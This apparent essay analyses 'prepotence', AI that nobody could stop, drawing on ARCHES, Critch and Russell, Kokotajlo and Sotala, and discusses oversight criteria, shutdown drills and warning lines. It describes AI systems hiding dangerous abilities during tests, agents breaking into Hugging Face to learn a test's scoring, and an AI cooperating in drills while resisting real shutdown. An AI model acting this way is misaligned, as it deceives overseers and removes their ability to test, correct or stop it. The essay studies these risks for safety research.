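Developers who had not checked for prepotence, or had checked badly, could release an AI that was already prepotent. An AI could also become prepotent after release. Critch and Krueger give three reasons why the developers might miss this. They might lack information about what the AI was doing in the world, pay too little attention to the information they had, or pay attention but fail to work out what would follow. OpenAI's staff made the second mistake before the attack on Hugging Face, when they saw warnings but let the test continue.

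Tests before release can't detect prepotence that arises later, because its causes don't exist yet. These causes might include millions of copies of the AI, people's dependence on it, or a new algorithm that somebody else publishes. Before release, developers could only try to forecast them.

Critch and Russell tell a story about a much smaller failure of this kind. A company creates a chatbot that advises people about stress. In a six-month trial, users say it helps, and almost none regret using it. The company then publishes a free version that runs offline, and over half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often tells users to distance themselves from the source of their stress. This was harmless in the trial, but now whole groups of friends receive the same advice and take it more seriously. Many leave their jobs or colleges together, and unemployment rises.

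The trial missed the problem because it had not recruited groups of friends. If 1,000 people out of 10 million took part, and each had ten close friends, the average participant would have had 0.001 friends in the trial. Once half the population used the bot, the average user would have five friends who also used it. The trial's results could have been accurate for every participant without showing the company what happens when friends follow the same advice.

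Critch and Russell suggest that AI systems should behave more cautiously as the number of copies grows. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies do the same, the park becomes overcrowded. To adjust its behaviour, each copy would need to know roughly how many others exist. The stress bot in their story could not easily find out, because people can run it offline.

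### When a system hides its abilities

Tests before release could in principle detect an AI that was already dangerous, but only if the AI displayed its abilities during testing. Critch and Krueger describe two ways those abilities might stay hidden. A system that can plan and reason about people might learn that it achieves its assigned objective more often by getting around the measures meant to keep prepotent systems from being deployed. Developers might also unintentionally select for concealment, even in systems that don't plan it, by discarding every version that displays a dangerous ability.

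Suppose a company trains 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of which have a dangerous ability, and 10 of those 100 don't reveal it in tests. The company discards the 90 that do, which cuts the share of dangerous versions from 10% to about 1% (10 of the remaining 910). But repeating the tests would achieve nothing, because the 10 dangerous versions have already passed them. If the company trained its next models from one of those 10, they might all inherit the hidden ability.

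A system that behaves differently in tests must have some way of telling tests from ordinary use. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that advanced models sometimes recognise a test and mention it in their written reasoning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also seem to have recognised that they were being tested. According to METR, they appeared to have broken in mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

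A model can recognise a test without hiding an ability in it, and those agents were trying to score higher, not lower. But this evidence weakens any safety claim that rests only on good behaviour in tests. Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by examining a model's inner workings, which is the first of Critch and Krueger's research directions. They think that recognising prepotence reliably would take a rigorous scientific theory that accounts for systems that conceal it.

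### Measuring the developers

Regulators could also look at what an AI developer has instead of how its AI behaves. One of Critch and Krueger's 29 research directions is to find "capacity oversight criteria", which would describe the resources and skills that a research group would need, or that would be enough, to build a prepotent AI. Governments could then require any group that met the criteria to register and accept outside inspection. Farms in the United States already face extra rules once they pass a certain size or store a certain amount of fuel. For AI, the thresholds might be set on processing power, data and communication bandwidth.

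It matters whether the criteria describe what is necessary or what is sufficient to build a prepotent AI. Suppose that nobody can build one with fewer than 10,000 chips, and that anybody can with a million. A rule for groups with over 10,000 chips would cover every dangerous group and hundreds of harmless ones, while a rule for groups with over a million would burden no group unnecessarily but would miss a talented one that managed with 50,000. Critch and Krueger want research to narrow the gap between these thresholds. That would help society decide which work is obviously safe, which needs only the developers' own precautions, which needs outside oversight, and which nobody should do.

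Critch and Krueger propose starting with games, since researchers can't find the answer by building many prepotent AIs and seeing what each one required. Researchers would measure how extra speed, memory and parallel processing help a program beat people or other programs. They would then study contests between systems that learn at different rates, to find out when the faster learner gains a lasting advantage. Combined with models of human thinking, the results might indicate how fast an AI would have to learn before society could no longer adapt to it. The eventual goal is a theory that predicts which of two systems would dominate without anyone having to run the contest.

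Such experiments are far from a test of prepotence. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but people facing a dangerous AI could change the rules, for instance by cutting off its electricity. An AI technology could also become prepotent without defeating anyone, because people depended on it. A theory of competition might apply well to a self-copying machine, but it would be less useful for understanding an economy of automated firms that people had willingly built.

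The research could also backfire. Experiments in which AI systems dominate people or one another might produce systems that are good at dominating in general. Malicious groups could learn from published criteria what to acquire. Developers might stay just below the limit, as drivers keep close to the speed limit, so Critch and Krueger advise regulators to set the limit with this in mind.

Critch and Russell returned to the idea in 2023, suggesting that heavy use of computing could trigger oversight. They cited Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, who had told the US Senate that companies should have to report large AI projects. His examples were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

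A fixed limit of this kind becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled every year. If that continued for five years, developers could reach the same ability with

10²⁷ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

operations, less than half a percent of the original number. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring in more and more developers. Criteria that apply to one developer at a time would also miss AI systems that are prepotent only in combination. For this reason Critch and Russell want some institution to monitor computing and communications around the world as a whole.

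### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI companies already use thresholds, but these concern what a model can do, not whether people could stop it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has levels called High and Critical for abilities such as hacking. Anthropic has a threshold for helping people develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model could cross any of these thresholds while running on a single guarded computer that anyone in the room could unplug. A less capable technology might also become impossible to stop without crossing any of them, once the whole economy relied on it.

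A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can add safeguards without waiting for proof and withhold the model's most dangerous abilities from most customers. These measures protect people only as long as the company can enforce them. Researchers would have to study people as well as the model to find out whether people could stop it after it had spread.

### Could a drill show that people are still in control?

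If governments took a similarly cautious approach to prepotence, they would treat an AI technology as prepotent unless somebody could show that it was not. This may be easier than it sounds, because an AI is not prepotent if even one group can stop it. Governments would need to find such a group and check from time to time that it could still stop what the AI was doing to the world, but they would not have to predict everything the AI could do.

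Regular drills would be one way to check whether people can still manage without AI. Suppose AI systems run a country's electricity grid, and once a year engineers run one region without them. In the first year, the engineers take two days to restore full service. In the third year they take five, because some engineers have retired, and in the sixth they take 20. They can still do it, but the government can see from the trend that they are losing the ability, well before it is gone. Testing only the software might have missed this decline, because the results could have been the same every year.

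A drill in one region can't prove that people could manage without the AI everywhere at once, since engineers from other regions might be helping. Also, as in a test of a model, an AI that could recognise a drill might cooperate then and resist a real shutdown. Drills are therefore a better test of dependence, where the main obstacle is a lack of human skill and equipment, than of whether an AI would fight back.

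The power to shut down an important AI system is dangerous because, as Critch and Krueger point out, anyone who captured it could threaten a society that depended on the system. They would give this power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would ensure it could be withdrawn from anyone suspected of abusing it. They also see this danger as a general argument against building any AI whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

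Critch and Krueger imagine "existential safety systems", organisations staffed by people, software or both, whose main purpose would be to protect humanity from extinction. One might track which regions were gaining the ability to manufacture something destructive, and another might issue shutdown commands to powerful AI systems. Such an organisation would have great power, so countries would argue over who should control it, and that dispute might prevent anyone from ever building it.

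Critch and Russell suggest a similar task for whatever institution oversees "the algorithmic economy", their term for the combined activity of the world's algorithms. It should assess whether humanity can still "shut down or redirect" that economy. This is close to a proposal to watch for prepotence, but it would be better to assess the two abilities separately, because people who could only redirect the economy would already have lost the ability to stop it.

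### Would the warning come too late?

A warning that an AI had just become prepotent would be useless to anyone who wanted to stop it. The warning has to come earlier, and the definition of prepotence understates how much earlier, because it supposes that people already agree. Real people would need time to reach agreement, so:

latest useful warning = T(prepotent) − time needed to agree

Governments took 14 years to agree to protect the ozone layer. In an earlier example, self-building factories became too well defended to defeat five years after the first one was built. If governments took 14 years to agree about the factories too, they would need a warning nine years before the first one was built. They might act faster in an obvious emergency, but factories that had changed little of the Earth might not look like one.

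In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo proposes watching for a "point of no return" that may come sooner, after which people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. People planning their careers often asked him when AI would take over, but he thought this was the wrong date for them to plan around, since ten years of training would be wasted on someone whose chance to help ended after five. Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea. Ord mentions climate change, whose effects may arrive long after the last chance to prevent them.

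Kokotajlo gives three examples in which the point of no return comes before any AI has political control:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The conquest itself may take years.
- Many weak, narrow AI systems are spreading through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than methods of making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing the process or keeping AI out of positions of power.
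- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously. Or the people trying to reduce the risk have themselves become worse at finding the truth.

The AI in these examples need not be prepotent yet, because if everyone agreed, the rivals could abandon their projects, firms could turn off their narrow AI systems, and political factions could stop using persuasion tools. The people Kokotajlo has in mind cannot bring about that agreement. His concept therefore concerns what one fairly small group can achieve under actual political conditions, rather than what all of humanity could achieve if united, which is the test for prepotence.

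The point of no return would usually come before prepotence, but it could come afterwards. Suppose nobody can stop automated factories from spreading, but people can still influence which gases the factories emit. Campaigners who persuaded governments to use that influence might greatly reduce the risk of extinction, even though the factories were already prepotent.

### No single day

When a point of no return arrives depends on what people can use to reverse course. Suppose a boat's leak grows by one litre a minute every minute. A crew with a bucket that removes 10 litres a minute will start to fall behind after 10 minutes, and a crew with a pump that removes 50 will start to fall behind after 50. Nobody could tell from the leak alone when either boat was lost. Likewise, AI risk doesn't pass the point of no return for everybody on the same date, since a head of government may still be able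 to act when a campaigner can't.

Influence may also fade gradually. Kokotajlo accepts that this could take several years and may have begun years ago. Suppose a group's influence over the future falls by 10% each year. The group would reach the point of no return after about seven years if that means losing half its influence, or about 22 if it means losing nine-tenths, and no single year in between stands out. Kokotajlo's advice to prefer plans that produce results early does not need an exact date, but an official deciding when to sound an alarm would need one.

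Prepotence avoids part of this difficulty. Whether an AI is prepotent does not depend on which group is asking, because the term covers every group. People can also lose the ability to stop an economy quite suddenly, if firms automate the last essential job. But prepotence still depends on the tools people have at the time and on how much harm they would accept to stop the AI.

Another possible warning line is a "major strategic advantage", which Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) defines as enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala argued that an AI could be extremely dangerous without the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described. An AI that could black out several countries for months might have a major strategic advantage even if armies could eventually destroy the computers it ran on.

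Watching for this lower bar would give people an earlier warning of an AI that could defeat them at first but not in the end. It would be less useful for a market of automated firms, because each firm might be too weak to cause a catastrophe alone. No firm would then have a major strategic advantage, even if people could not stop the firms as a group.

An invented history shows how these lines could fall in relation to one another:

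| Year | What happens | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A company releases AI software that runs factories. | None |
| 4 | One AI system could black out whole countries and cause mass deaths. | Major strategic advantage |
| 7 | The industry is so profitable that campaigners can no longer persuade any government to restrict it. | Point of no return, for the campaigners |
| 15 | The factories can supply and defend themselves, and no group could stop their growth. | Prepotence |
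| 25 | The factories have changed the Earth as much as humanity had. | None, though everyone can now see the change |
| 40 | One AI system becomes able to defeat all the others. | Decisive strategic advantage |
| 60 | Waste gases from the factories have made human extinction unavoidable. | Unsurvivability |

Most of this order could change, and some of the lines might never be crossed. But a decisive strategic advantage can't come before a major strategic advantage, because a system that could dominate the world could presumably also cause a catastrophe. Prepotence also can't come after unsurvivability, at least if human extinction counts as a large enough change to the Earth. In this history, someone who waited for visible damage on the scale of the impact condition would be 10 years too late to stop the factories and 18 years too late to help the campaigners.

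### The price of an early alarm

An earlier line gives people more time but produces more false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 AI systems would eventually become prepotent, and a test correctly flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, the test would flag about 51, and on average fewer than one of them would become prepotent. A flagged system would therefore have about a 2% chance of becoming prepotent, which is roughly 18 times the original 0.1% but still low.

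That might be a good reason to inspect the 51 systems more closely, but it would be a poor reason to declare each one an emergency. Critch and Krueger worry that if people raise too many unreasonable alarms about extinction, others will stop listening. They list three more things that could damage discussion of the subject. It could become tied to political parties, as climate change has. Researchers could grow afraid to share information that might help someone build a dangerous system. And the public could associate the topic with science fiction.

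Several stages of warning would reduce this problem. A simple test could trigger a closer inspection, the inspection could trigger a shutdown drill, and only a failed drill would count as an emergency. But each stage takes time, so this would work better if people slowly grew dependent on AI than if machines copied themselves every day.

### What became of the word

Early readers welcomed the concept. CHAI's announcement of ARCHES described prepotence as enough to pose a "substantial (arguably inevitable)" threat to human existence. ARCHES itself makes a weaker claim, allowing that people might survive a prepotent AI if its makers took enough care. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* suggested that prepotence might be more useful than superintelligence for analysing existential risk. It also raised the question of whether a superintelligence that was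 not prepotent made sense. It does under Critch and Krueger's definition, since the owners of a superintelligence might still be able to turn it off.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest, highlighted ARCHES. Its editor, Rohin Shah, explained that Critch and Krueger needed a new term because they were concerned with an AI system's impact. He loved how directly they stated their aim of preventing extinction, but he had doubts about the human fragility argument. He argued that a generally intelligent AI could easily keep people alive if it "wanted" to, just as people could preserve the habitats of deer. He thought people would probably be fine if they built AI that tried to do what humanity wanted. He worried more about many AI systems serving users in conflict, because the systems' combined effect would be closer to random.

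Critch does not use the word "prepotent" in his 2023 paper with Russell, which also does not cite ARCHES. The paper classifies AI risks in much the same way as ARCHES and begins with the same question, whether any one group was responsible. But Critch and Krueger ask whether the developers failed to recognise prepotence, while Critch and Russell ask whether the creators expected a major impact on society.

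Critch and Russell do not explain this, but the scope of their paper suggests a reason. It covers harm to society in general. Its stories include an email assistant that gradually makes its users distrust one another and an archive of artificial hate speech that leaks onto the internet. People could stop most of these technologies if they agreed to, so asking whether a technology was unstoppable would do little to distinguish the cases. The paper does include one that people find they can't stop, the production web, and describes it in ordinary words.

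Krueger's later work with Kulveit and colleagues is about "disempowerment", Bales writes about "takeover", and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write about "loss of control". None of these terms means quite the same as prepotence. Anyone following the debate about unstoppable AI has to search for all three terms and check whether each writer means that nobody could stop the AI or only that nobody is likely to.
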